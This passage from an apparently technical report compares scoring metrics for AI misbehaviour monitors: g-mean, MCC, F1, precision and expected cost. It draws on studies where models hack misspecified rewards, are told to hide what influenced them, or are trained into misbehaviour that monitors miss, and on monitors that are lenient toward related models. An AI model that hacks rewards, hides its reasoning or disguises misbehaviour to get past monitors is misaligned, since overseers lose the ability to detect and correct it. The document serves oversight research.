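A third group of researchers thinks both scores leave out too much. Chicco and Jurman argue for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the monitor's answers and the truth. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020), they object that F1 and accuracy can be far too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023), they propose MCC as the standard score for all two-class classification.

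Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue against balanced accuracy in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. They consider four rates: TPR, TNR, precision, and negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged transcripts that are clean. A high MCC guarantees that all four are high, while a high balanced accuracy guarantees this only for TPR, TNR and at least one of the other two.

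Their formula shows how MCC relates to the other scores. If f is the share of transcripts that the monitor flags, then

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π) / (f(1 − f))].

For the example monitor, π is 0.10, f is 0.17 and J is 0.70, so MCC is 0.56.

In one example from Chicco and colleagues, there are 101 positives and 99,900 negatives. The classifier catches 100 of the positives but raises 5,000 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy and g-mean are both 0.97, but its MCC is 0.136 because only 2% of its flags are correct. The low MCC is a useful warning for anyone who has to act on those flags. Chicco and colleagues add that it does not mean the classifier is close to guessing, since a flag makes the condition about 19 times as likely as before. They recommend J for measuring how far a classifier is from guessing.

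MCC has the drawback of depending on prevalence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) shows that it is lower when positives are very rare or very common. The example monitor's MCC is 0.47 at a prevalence of 0.9, 0.70 at 0.5 and 0.23 at 0.01. Prevalence can also change which of two monitors has the higher MCC. When half of the transcripts are positives, the monitor at (0.99, 0.60) scores 0.64 and the one at (0.78, 0.78) scores 0.56, but when a tenth are, they score 0.36 and 0.38.

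Chicco and colleagues accept this limit. They describe one classifier with both rates at 0.7, tested at a prevalence of 0.5, and another with both rates at 0.8, tested at a prevalence of 0.05. The first has the higher MCC (0.4 against 0.3), although the second would do better on either data set. They therefore advise against comparing MCCs from data sets with different prevalences, and recommend comparing J instead. This rules out MCC for comparing the monitorability of AI systems that misbehave at different rates, which is what OpenAI uses g-mean² for.

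Li opposes making MCC the universal standard. He argues that a good classifier need not have both high precision and high negative predictive value, because these are not properties of the classifier itself. Li compared 18 scores in 156 simulated data scenarios with different prevalences. Scores that depended less on prevalence ranked the same classifiers more consistently, and AUC was the most consistent of all. However, AUC needs ratings to rank by, and it reduces to balanced accuracy for a monitor that only answers yes or no.

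MCC is most useful when choosing among monitors for one system whose misbehaviour rate is known. Even then, the developer can't tell from a low MCC which of the four rates is low.

### Reporting both rates

Papers can also avoid the choice by reporting TPR and TNR separately. Opitz recommends considering this when there are only a few classes. Collot and colleagues object that this often leaves no clear winner, because one judge may have the higher TPR and another the higher TNR. Judges with rates of (0.99, 0.60) and (0.78, 0.78) conflict in this way. A single score ranks them, but only by imposing a trade-off between the two kinds of error that the reader may not accept.

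When one monitor is at least as good as another on both rates and better on one, no summary score is needed to see that it is better. Balanced accuracy always ranks it higher, and so does g-mean unless the same rate is 0 for both monitors. A summary score is still useful for a chart that covers dozens of models and tests, and papers can print the rates next to it, as the study on implicit influence does in an appendix.

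If a paper reports both balanced accuracy and g-mean², readers can work out the two rates, but not which is the TPR and which is the TNR. Twice the balanced accuracy is the sum of the rates, and g-mean² is their product. For a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and a g-mean² of 0.72, the rates add up to 1.70 and multiply to 0.72, so they are 0.80 and 0.90. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the monitor misses a fifth of all misbehaviour or wrongly flags a fifth of the clean transcripts.

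Opitz gives another reason to publish the separate rates. If TPR and TNR stay the same in a new setting, anyone with an estimate of the prevalence there can calculate the precision to expect. But precision measured at one prevalence isn't enough to calculate TPR and TNR.

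## When do precision and the base rate have to be counted?

Once a monitor is in use, somebody has to read the transcripts it flags. The number of flags depends on how common misbehaviour is, which g-mean does not take into account. If nearly all transcripts are clean, two monitors with almost the same g-mean can differ by thousands of false alarms.

Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000,000 transcripts and misbehaves in 100 of them.

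| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 | 0.99 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 0.02 | 0.970 |
| Precise | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 95 | 100 | 49% | 0.64 | 0.975 |
| Sensitive | 0.96 | 0.99 | 96 | 9,999 | 0.95% | 0.02 | 0.975 |

The precise monitor raises a hundredth as many false alarms as the baseline. If each flag takes five minutes to read, reviewers need 16 hours instead of 841. Yet g-mean rises by only 0.005. It could hardly have risen further, because a TPR of 0.95 limits g-mean to at most √0.95, or 0.9747.

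G-mean's ranking of the monitors is a bigger problem than the small gap between their scores. The sensitive monitor has a g-mean of 0.9749 and the precise one 0.9746, so the monitor that ranks higher catches one more case of misbehaviour but raises about 9,900 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy ranks them the same way, by an even smaller margin.

### The base-rate fallacy

People often judge what a test result means without considering how common the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do.

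Hand and colleagues describe the same problem in fraud detection. A system correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent and 99% of legitimate card transactions, so its g-mean is 0.99. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 100,000 transactions produce 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so 91% of the alerts are false. Most of the investigation money is therefore spent on investigating honest customers, who may resent it.

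Axelsson's main subject is software that looks for intruders in computer networks. He imagines a small site that records 1,000,000 log entries a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions has 58% real alarms, so the false positive rate matters much more here than the TPR.

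If ten log entries count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would then produce about 100 false alarms a day, which one security officer could perhaps check. But at most 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expects the officer to start ignoring the alarms. He cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which seem to show that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He had no such studies for computer security, and he also assumed the intrusion rate.

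He concludes that we should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions we expect to detect rather than the greatest possible number of false alarms. TNR uses the greatest possible number, and so does the g-mean, because it is calculated from TNR. Precision and F1 roughly follow his recommendation, since they depend on the number of false alarms per positive.

A low base rate also makes the absence of a flag look more reassuring than it is. Of the transcripts that the baseline monitor leaves unflagged, 99.9995% are clean, but the figure would be 99.99% for a monitor that never flags anything.

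Axelsson also asks how much material counts as one case, a question that applies to AI monitors. Suppose a monitor checks each step of a transcript separately, with a false positive rate of 0.1% per step. If its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 9.5% of clean 100-step transcripts. Readers can't work out the reviewers' workload from a false positive rate unless they know whether the rate is per step or per transcript.

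### Alerts from a monitor in use

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the monitor had covered tens of millions of agent transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level.

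That is about seven alerts a day, and fewer than one per 10,000 transcripts. Even if every alert had been false, the false positive rate at this level of severity would have been no more than about 0.01%. A rate of 1% would have meant at least 100,000 false alarms. Monitors in use can therefore have a TNR above 0.9999, which makes g-mean practically equal to the square root of TPR. In that range, g-mean is practically the same whether a monitor raises seven false alarms a day or none.

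These figures don't give us the precision, which depends on how many of the 1,000 alerts were real. They don't give us the TPR either. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported by other routes, as well as additional incidents, but employees can only report what they notice.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve shows a monitor's precision and TPR at every threshold. Unlike the ROC curve, it changes with prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for precision-recall curves when negatives greatly outnumber positives, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. At one point on the ROC curve of a simulated classifier, the TPR is 0.5 and the false positive rate is 0.16. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the classifier catches 500 positives and raises 160 false alarms, so its precision is about 75%. With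 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms and its precision is about 25%.

Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation also contains two classifiers with equal areas under the ROC curve (AUC). One does well among the highest-rated cases, and the other does badly there but well among the lowest-rated. The figures in this table follow from the rating distributions they used, with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

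| | Good among the highest ratings | Poor among the highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| G-mean at the best threshold | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| False alarms when it catches 200 positives | 16 | 543 |
| TPR at a false positive rate of 1% | 32% | 4% |

If we exchange positives and negatives and reverse the ratings, each of the two classifiers becomes the other, so any score that treats the classes symmetrically and ignores prevalence gives both the same best result. But they are very different for a team that can review only a few hundred flags.

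Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar disagreement on real data. They compared five programs that search a worm's genome for genes of a certain type, on a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, at 0.886 compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had the larger area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.106 compared with 0.054. Both of these areas are low, but guessing would have scored about 0.008. Baygin and colleagues also found that a classifier's ranking stayed informative at a prevalence of 0.01, although its precision was low.

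McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve differ in how much they reward correcting different mistakes. They argue that the choice between them should not depend on how rare positives are, though many researchers have concluded that the precision-recall area is better when positives are rare.

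Their proof relies on swapping a clean case with the positive ranked just below it. The swap raises AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but it raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the pair is near the top. If the most suspicious transcript is clean and the next contains misbehaviour, swapping them raises the precision at that positive from 1/2 to 1. If the pair is instead at ranks 100 and 101, and the positive is the tenth positive in the list, its precision rises only from 10/101 to 10/100. The first gain is about 500 times larger.

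McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms do much more harm than misses, and AUC when misses do more harm or nobody knows how much harm each does. The precision-recall area may suit a monitor whose flags go to a small team, while AUC probably suits one that guards against a rare catastrophe, even though positives are just as rare there.

They also warn that the precision-recall area favours groups in which positives are common. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, choosing improvements by this area mainly helped the first group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, it made the classifier worse on the second group. On four real data sets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and clearer when the prevalences differed more. A developer who tuned one monitor for several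 AI systems in this way could neglect the systems that rarely misbehave.

The belief they criticise is widespread. A search of more than 1.5 million papers found it in 424, of which 167 gave no source. Of the other 257, 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

McDermott and colleagues' reply to one criticism of AUC also weakens part of the case against g-mean. Critics complain that AUC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare. The reply is that when we compare models, it doesn't matter how high a score is, only whether it rewards the right improvements. By that standard, the baseline monitor's 0.970 and the precise monitor's 0.975 are not a serious problem, since the better monitor scores higher. But the reply doesn't justify g-mean's ranking of the sensitive monitor above the precise one.

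### The cost of each error

Whether the sensitive monitor really is worse depends on how much harm a miss does. The expected cost of a monitor's errors, per transcript, is

cost = π·c_miss·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·c_alarm·FPR,

where c_miss is the cost of one missed case and c_alarm is the cost of one false alarm. The table gives the total for 1,000,000 transcripts, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

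| Monitor | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 1,000 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 20,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 9,999 | 14,999 | 109,999 |
| Precise | 5 | 100 | 5,100 | 100,100 |
| Sensitive | 4 | 9,999 | 13,999 | 89,999 |

The sensitive monitor is better than the precise one if one miss is worse than 9,899 false alarms. At five minutes per false alarm, that is about 825 hours of work. A developer might accept that much work to catch an agent sabotaging its safety research, but not to catch one that had skipped a unit test. G-mean ranks the two monitors the same way in both cases.

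Balanced accuracy ranks monitors in the same order as cost does if π·c_miss = (1 − π)·c_alarm. The miss rate and the false positive rate then have equal weight, so the cost is a constant times one minus balanced accuracy. This requires a miss to be r times as bad as a false alarm, where r is the number of negatives per positive (9,999 here). Saito and Rehmsmeier's explanation of cost curves uses such an example, with 9% positives and costs of 91 for a miss and 9 for a false alarm. They suggest that researchers who don't know the costs can estimate them from the class sizes. However, misbehaviour doesn't become more harmful just because it becomes rarer.

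G-mean has no such condition, because no fixed pair of costs reproduces its ranking of monitors. Monitors with (TPR, TNR) of (0.64, 1.00), (0.80, 0.80) and (1.00, 0.64) all have a g-mean of 0.80. For the first two to cost the same, a gain of 0.16 in TPR must be worth a loss of 0.20 in TNR, so a point of TPR must be worth 1.25 points of TNR. For the last two to cost the same, it must be worth 0.80 points, so no fixed pair of costs can make all three equal.

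The relative weight of misses and false alarms in g-mean depends on the monitor. Near any given pair of rates, a miss lowers g-mean r·TNR/TPR times as much as a false alarm does. If both rates are above 0.9, this ratio is within about 11% of r, so g-mean and balanced accuracy usually rank good monitors similarly. For a monitor with a TPR of 0.20 and a TNR of 0.99, the ratio is about five times r.

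A threshold with a high F1 can still have a high cost. Baygin and colleagues compared several rules for setting a threshold, and the one with the highest F1 (0.738) also had the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases. Their figures fit a prevalence of 0.10 and a miss that costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Maximising F1 means flagging cases whose probability of being positive is above half the best F1, here 0.37, which amounts to treating a miss as only 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

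Reading a correct flag also takes time. Hand and colleagues describe a measure for card fraud that assigns a cost of 1 to every investigation, whether or not the alert was right, and a cost of k to each missed fraud. Because the number of frauds is fixed, catching one more removes a cost of k and adds a cost of 1. The measure therefore ranks systems as the cost formula does when a miss is k − 1 times as bad as a false alarm.

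Calculating an expected cost requires an estimate of prevalence, which may be wrong. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested the effect of such errors on 30 biomedical imaging tasks. After the researchers adjusted a classifier's probabilities to the prevalence they expected in use, its ordinary decision rule had close to the lowest cost, even when their estimate was inexact.

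### TPR at a low false positive rate

A developer who can't decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms may still know how many flags the reviewers can read. If they can read 200 per million transcripts, and up to 100 of those flags may be real misbehaviour, they can handle about 100 false alarms. The false positive rate can then be no higher than 1 in 10,000, and the developer can choose the monitor with the highest TPR at that rate. Hand and colleagues list fixing one rate and comparing the other as an option when the class sizes in future use are unknown.

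The resulting score doesn't change with prevalence, so researchers can use it, like g-mean, to compare AI systems that misbehave at different rates. Unlike g-mean, it distinguishes between Saito and Rehmsmeier's mirror-image classifiers, which have TPRs of 32% and 4% at a false positive rate of 1%.

The method requires a monitor that gives ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, and a test set with many clean transcripts. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean transcripts with no false alarms.

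### Precision and F1 at a stated prevalence

At any prevalence, the ratio of correct flags to false alarms is TPR/FPR divided by r, the number of benign cases per case of misbehaviour. At least half of the flags are therefore correct only if TPR/FPR is at least r. Nobody knows the future prevalence exactly, so it makes sense to calculate precision for a range of prevalences.

| Prevalence | Precision, baseline monitor | Precision, precise monitor |
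|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 49% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |

The first row shows what a developer would measure on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, where both monitors look nearly perfect.

Siblini and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, apply the same correction to F1. They choose a reference prevalence π₀ and multiply the false positives by

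π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

before they calculate precision. The example monitor from the first section has 80 true positives and 90 false positives at a prevalence of 0.10. For a reference prevalence of 0.01, the factor is 11, so the 90 false positives count as 990. Precision falls to 0.07 and F1 to 0.14, as if the system had misbehaved in 1% of its transcripts. On card fraud data with a prevalence of 0.17%, the formula gave almost the same values as the older method of discarding random cases until the classes had the desired proportions.

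*Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) used a correction of this kind to compare an alarm system's precision on two sets of intensive-care patients with different rates of circulatory failure. It rescaled the false alarm counts in one set to match the prevalence in the other.

Calibrated F1 does not depend on how often the system misbehaves, but the choice of π₀ can decide which monitor scores higher. Collot and colleagues' two judges have equal F1 scores at a prevalence of about 0.115, so one scores higher when π₀ is 0.15 and the other when π₀ is 0.05. On four data sets in which positives made up less than 1% of cases, Siblini and colleagues found that calibrated scores with a π₀ of 0.5 ranked classifiers more as AUC did than as the uncalibrated scores did. They recommend a realistic value, such as the average prevalence in past data, or the lowest prevalence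 that a developer expects in use, to anticipate the worst case.

F1 also becomes easier to interpret when it is converted to F/(2 − F), which equals TP/(TP + FP + FN), as Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) propose in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*. The precise monitor scores 0.475, meaning that 95 of the 200 transcripts that contained misbehaviour or drew a flag did both. The new score ranks monitors exactly as F1 does, so it depends on prevalence in the same way.

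### A second check before anyone reads the flags

Developers can also reduce the number of flags that reach people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between having security teams act on every alarm, which wastes money, and having them ignore alarms, which makes the detector useless. OpenAI's monitor grades each interaction by severity and alerts human investigators to potential anomalies. AINews reports that this design is meant to keep human review to a small amount.

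Suppose a second monitor, as good as the baseline and with independent errors, checks everything the baseline flags, and people read only what both flag. The pair catches 90 of the 100 cases instead of 95, and raises about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999. Precision rises from 0.94% to 47%. But g-mean falls from 0.970 to 0.950, because TPR drops by about five points and TNR could rise by at most one point.

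The second check lowers expected loss unless a miss is more than about 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm. In practice it would help less, because two monitors built on similar language models would probably misclassify some of the same transcripts.

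## Do the two rates stay the same when the rate of misbehaviour changes?

The two rates often change when the rate of misbehaviour changes. G-mean is independent of prevalence only if TPR and TNR do not change with it. That requires the remaining positives to be as easy to catch, on average, as those that disappeared, and the negatives to be as easy to clear as before. Baygin and colleagues likewise say that their list of scores that stay fixed applies only when data sets differ in class mix alone.

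Discarding a random half of the positives from a test set meets the condition, apart from sampling error. Retraining an AI system or rewriting its prompt may not meet it, because either change could remove some kinds of misbehaviour and leave others.

### Evidence from medical tests

Medicine relies on the same assumption and has far more data to check it. The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to treat sensitivity and specificity (TPR and TNR) as "inherently stable", but adds that they can vary with prevalence in practice.

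Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, covering 416 studies. For each meta-analysis, they modelled how the two rates changed with prevalence, the share of patients who had the disease. Prevalence had a statistically significant effect on at least one of the rates in 8 of the 23, and some of the changes reached 40 percentage points. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity did not change in a consistent direction.

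In a much larger sample of 6,909 studies, from Cochrane reviews published between 2003 and 2020, both rates varied with prevalence. Compared with the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, the quarter with the highest had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a sick patient and 0.47 times the odds of clearing a healthy one. If the example monitor's rates of 0.80 and 0.90 shifted by the same factors, its TPR would rise to 0.85 and its TNR would fall to 0.81. G-mean would fall only from 0.85 to 0.83, because the shifts partly cancel out.

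For some tests, the two rates hardly change with prevalence. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay for the diagnosis of Clostridium difficile*, a meta-analysis of a test for a gut infection, found a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.96 where prevalence was below 15%, and 0.97 and 0.95 where it was higher. So the assumption that the rates stay the same can be roughly right for one test and badly wrong for another.

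### Borderline cases and wrong labels

Leeflang and colleagues think the variation probably comes from differences between patients that affect both prevalence and the two rates. For instance, a specialist clinic's patients are more likely to be sick than a family doctor's, and the sick ones may also be more obviously sick.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows how both rates can change when a disease is defined by a cut-off on a continuous trait, such as blood sugar. If the population's average falls, fewer people are above the cut-off, and those who are tend to be only just above it, where a test easily misses them. Healthy people tend to be further below it, so the test is less likely to flag them by mistake. In the article's example, sensitivity falls and specificity rises as the disease becomes rarer, and each varies by 30%.

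Some misbehaviour is also a matter of degree. Flattery, for example, ranges from ordinary politeness to endorsing a falsehood, so somebody has to decide where sycophancy begins. Suppose that severity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the monitor measures it with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 and uses the correct cut-off. The table shows how the two rates change as the system's average severity falls.

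| Prevalence | TPR | TNR | G-mean | F1 | F1 if both rates stayed at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both rates change by 14 points, but g-mean barely changes. F1 still falls, though much less than it would with fixed rates, because the monitor raises fewer false alarms when most clean transcripts are far from the cut-off. For misbehaviour that varies by degree, calculations that assume fixed rates may therefore exaggerate how much prevalence affects F1.

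Labelling errors can also make a rate appear to change. Suppose the labelling process wrongly marks 1% of clean transcripts as misbehaviour. At a prevalence of 10%, the example monitor's measured TPR is 0.74 instead of 0.80, because some of the supposed positives are clean and the monitor correctly doesn't flag most of them. At a prevalence of 1%, about half of the supposed positives are clean, and the measured TPR falls to 0.45, even though the monitor and the kind of misbehaviour are the same. The apparent drop in OpenAI's sandbagging test, described earlier, had a similar cause.

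### When training removes the obvious misbehaviour

The shifts in the two rates don't have to cancel out. Suppose a model misbehaves blatantly in 8% of its transcripts and subtly in 2%. The monitor catches 98% of the blatant cases and 40% of the subtle ones, and its TNR is 0.95. Training then cuts blatant misbehaviour to 0.5% of transcripts and leaves subtle misbehaviour at 2%.

The overall TPR is the average of the two detection rates, weighted by how common each kind is. Before training it is

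(8 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.86,

and afterwards it is

(0.5 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.40) / 2.5 = 0.52.

G-mean falls from 0.91 to 0.70, although the monitor is exactly as good at catching each kind as it was before. (F1 falls further, from 0.75 to 0.30.)

The lower TPR is correct and useful to anyone who relies on the monitor, because the monitor now misses 48% of this model's misbehaviour, up from 14%. But the drop does not show that training made the model's reasoning harder to read. The model is still safer than before training, since the monitor now misses 121 cases in every 10,000 transcripts instead of 136.

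To remove the effect of the mix, a researcher can calculate a TPR for each kind of misbehaviour and average them with fixed weights. With weights of 80% and 20%, the TPR is 0.86 both before and after training. Epidemiologists adjust death rates for age in a similar way. But the adjusted TPR can hide a serious problem. Suppose that training had instead taught the model to disguise its blatant misbehaviour, so that 0.5% of transcripts were blatant cases and 9.5% were subtle ones.

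| | Before training | Blatant cases removed | Blatant cases disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| TPR | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| TPR with fixed weights | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| G-mean | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Missed cases per 10,000 transcripts | 136 | 121 | 571 |

The adjusted TPR is the same in all three columns, even though the disguised misbehaviour leads to more than four times as many misses. G-mean falls, but it falls by almost as much when training only removes the blatant cases. Readers need the prevalence and TPR of each kind of misbehaviour to tell the two outcomes apart.

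### Negatives that mention the instruction

The negatives can change as well. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* tested seven reasoning models with irrelevant details that might sway their answers, such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. The user either mentions the detail in passing (the implicit version) or tells the model to act on it and hide having done so (the explicit version). The positives are the cases where the model's behaviour shifted.

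| Task | Version | TPR | TNR with the nudge present | G-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | Implicit | 16.2% | 97.1% | 0.159 |
| | Explicit | 62.3% | 61.3% | 0.487 |
| Numerical rating | Implicit | 57.4% | 71.9% | 0.486 |
| | Explicit | 68.5% | 52.6% | 0.496 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | Implicit | 18.7% | 91.2% | 0.177 |
| | Explicit | 60.3% | 74.7% | 0.516 |

The detection rate (TPR) is 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher in the explicit version, but g-mean² is only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 higher. If the explicit version had kept the implicit version's TNR, g-mean² would have risen by about 0.45, 0.09 and 0.39. For the rating task, the lower TNR cancels nearly all of the gain.

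TNR is lower in the explicit version because its negatives are different. A negative in the implicit version is usually a transcript in which the detail didn't sway the model. In the explicit version, the model was told to change its answer and didn't, but its chain of thought may still discuss the instruction. The monitor often flags these transcripts because its prompt counts deference to the user's request as influence. These flags are false positives because the model didn't change its answer, even if it considered doing so.

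The monitor may also too readily treat a mention as an influence. A person labelled 120 of the positives without seeing the monitor's verdicts and disagreed with it on 14. In 10 of those, the monitor had answered yes and the person no, mostly because the model had discussed the detail and then dismissed it. The check included no negatives, so it doesn't show how many of the false alarms in the table have the same explanation.

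These flags should count as errors when testing whether monitors can spot a changed answer, but they are useful for finding out whether a model has received a covert instruction. Comparing g-mean² between the two versions mixes a real difference in detection with a difference in what the negatives contain.

### One flag, two verdicts

Yan and Hewitt (2026) scored the same kind of flag both ways in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a reward that matched the task and the other with a flawed reward that favoured a different behaviour. In the coding task, for example, the model received the flawed reward only for programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one. The monitor read the task and the chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing some other aim.

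Their "intervention" g-mean² measures how well the monitor detects hacks. It uses the two TNRs described earlier and a TPR adjusted for hacks that would have happened anyway. Their "reward-intent" g-mean² measures how well the monitor identifies which reward the model was trained on, so every transcript from the model with the flawed reward counts as a positive, even if it contains no hack. Flagging a transcript from that model that contains no hack lowers the intervention score and raises the reward-intent score. Both scores can be perfect only if the model with the flawed reward hacks every time.

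At first both scores were low, averaging 0.13 and 0.17 over three models and three tasks, because the monitor caught only 18% of the hacks. Yan and Hewitt then had a language model infer a description of the reward from sampled outputs and their scores, and trained the models to state that description in their reasoning. The monitor's TPR rose to 0.85. The intervention score rose by 0.24 and the reward-intent score by 0.42, so the benefit looks almost twice as large on the reward-intent score.

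The gap is widest for Nemotron on the coding task, where the model scored 0.15 on intervention g-mean² and 0.97 on reward-intent g-mean². Nemotron hacked in 66% of its outputs. A reward-intent score of 0.97 means the monitor flagged nearly all of its transcripts, including roughly nine in ten or more of those without a hack. Many of these flags could be reasonable. A program that fails every test earns no flawed reward and counts as a non-hack, even if the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to write buggy code. Yan and Hewitt therefore attribute most of the extra false alarms on models with the flawed reward to the labels.

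The reward-intent score seems better for a developer who wants to know whether training has gone wrong, because a failed attempt to cheat is also evidence that it has. The intervention score is more relevant to a filter that blocks bad outputs, although it is odd to want such a filter to let through a program that fails every test.

The new training also caused false alarms that count as errors under both scores. In the task of judging two responses, the correct reward was higher for equal marks because human raters had liked both responses equally. Under the inferred description, the properly trained models were to give equal marks "regardless of response quality", and the monitor flagged reasoning that followed this instruction.

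### Monitors that favour some models

The rates can also depend on which model wrote the transcript, and no choice of score fixes this. Collot and colleagues assume that a judge's TPR and FPR are the same for every model it assesses, and they warn that the assumption fails if a judge favours its own outputs or those of related models.

Suppose the example monitor judges two models that each misbehave in 10% of transcripts. On an unrelated model, it has its usual TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10, so it flags 17% of transcripts. On a model from its own family, it is more lenient, with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.05, so it flags 10.5%. A researcher who corrected both figures with the usual rates would estimate that the related model misbehaves in only 0.7% of its transcripts.

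G-mean would be 0.85 for the unrelated model and 0.75 for the related one. Here the monitor's leniency makes the related model look better behaved but harder to monitor. Collot and colleagues recommend including responses from several models in the labelled set to capture such biases. The researchers would also have to calculate TPR and TNR separately for each model, because pooling the responses would average out the bias.

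### What to hold fixed in a comparison

Researchers can compare monitors by running them all on the same transcripts with the same labels, so the positives and negatives are the same for every monitor. AI systems are harder to compare because each one produces its own transcripts, but researchers can still use the same tasks, prompts and definitions of misbehaviour, and the same monitor with the same instructions and threshold.

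The study of implicit influence shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the detection rate. In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the nudges so that a model had to connect several facts before it could act on them. Only some nudges could be rewritten, so the researchers recalculated the detection rate for the original wording on that subset. For coding, the detection rates for the two wordings on the subset were 84% and 82%, while the rate for the original wording on the full set was 93%. Comparing the rewritten nudges with the full set would have suggested a drop of around ten points, almost all of it due to the selection of tasks.

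A prompt can change a monitor's detection rate even when the rate of misbehaviour hardly changes. When a system prompt told models to focus on practical factors, they switched their choices almost as often as before, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%. Prompts can also make monitoring too easy, because a monitor can succeed just by noticing that the reasoning mentions a cue from the prompt. To prevent this, Yan and Hewitt gave both models in each pair identical inputs.

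The monitor should also read the same kind of text from every model, though developers don't always allow this. In the implicit-influence study, it read the full reasoning of four models but only summaries of the three Claude models' reasoning, so differences between Claude and the others may partly come from the summaries.

The same study re-scored three of its tasks with two other language models and two other prompts, which helps to show whether the result depends on the original monitor. For binary choices and multiple-choice questions, detection remained much lower in the implicit version with all five monitors. For explicit nudges in coding, the detection rate ranged from 44% to 96%. These checks covered only positives, so they don't show whether the other monitors would have raised the same false alarms.

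The mix of misbehaviour is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because the systems determine it. Researchers can report the prevalence and TPR for each kind of misbehaviour, along with an average TPR that weights the kinds the same way for every system. They also need to count the same transcripts as negatives each time and report separate TNRs for easy and hard negatives. If one system never shows a kind of misbehaviour, it has no TPR for that kind, and a fair comparison has to leave that kind out for every system.

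## How is the score estimated when confirmed misbehaviour is scarce?

When misbehaviour is rare, a monitor's TPR is hard to estimate because there are few positives to measure it on. If a system misbehaves in 1% of 1,000 transcripts, its monitor has only 10 positives to catch. A monitor that catches 9 of them has a measured TPR of 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98. With 90 catches out of 100, the interval would be 0.83 to 0.94. Both are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than adding and subtracting two standard errors.

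As misbehaviour becomes rarer, the expected F1 falls. The expected g-mean stays about the same, but any single measurement of it becomes less reliable.

### Sampling error in g-mean

The positives and the negatives are separate samples, so the errors in TPR and TNR are independent. The logarithm of g-mean² is log TPR + log TNR, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, which is approximately

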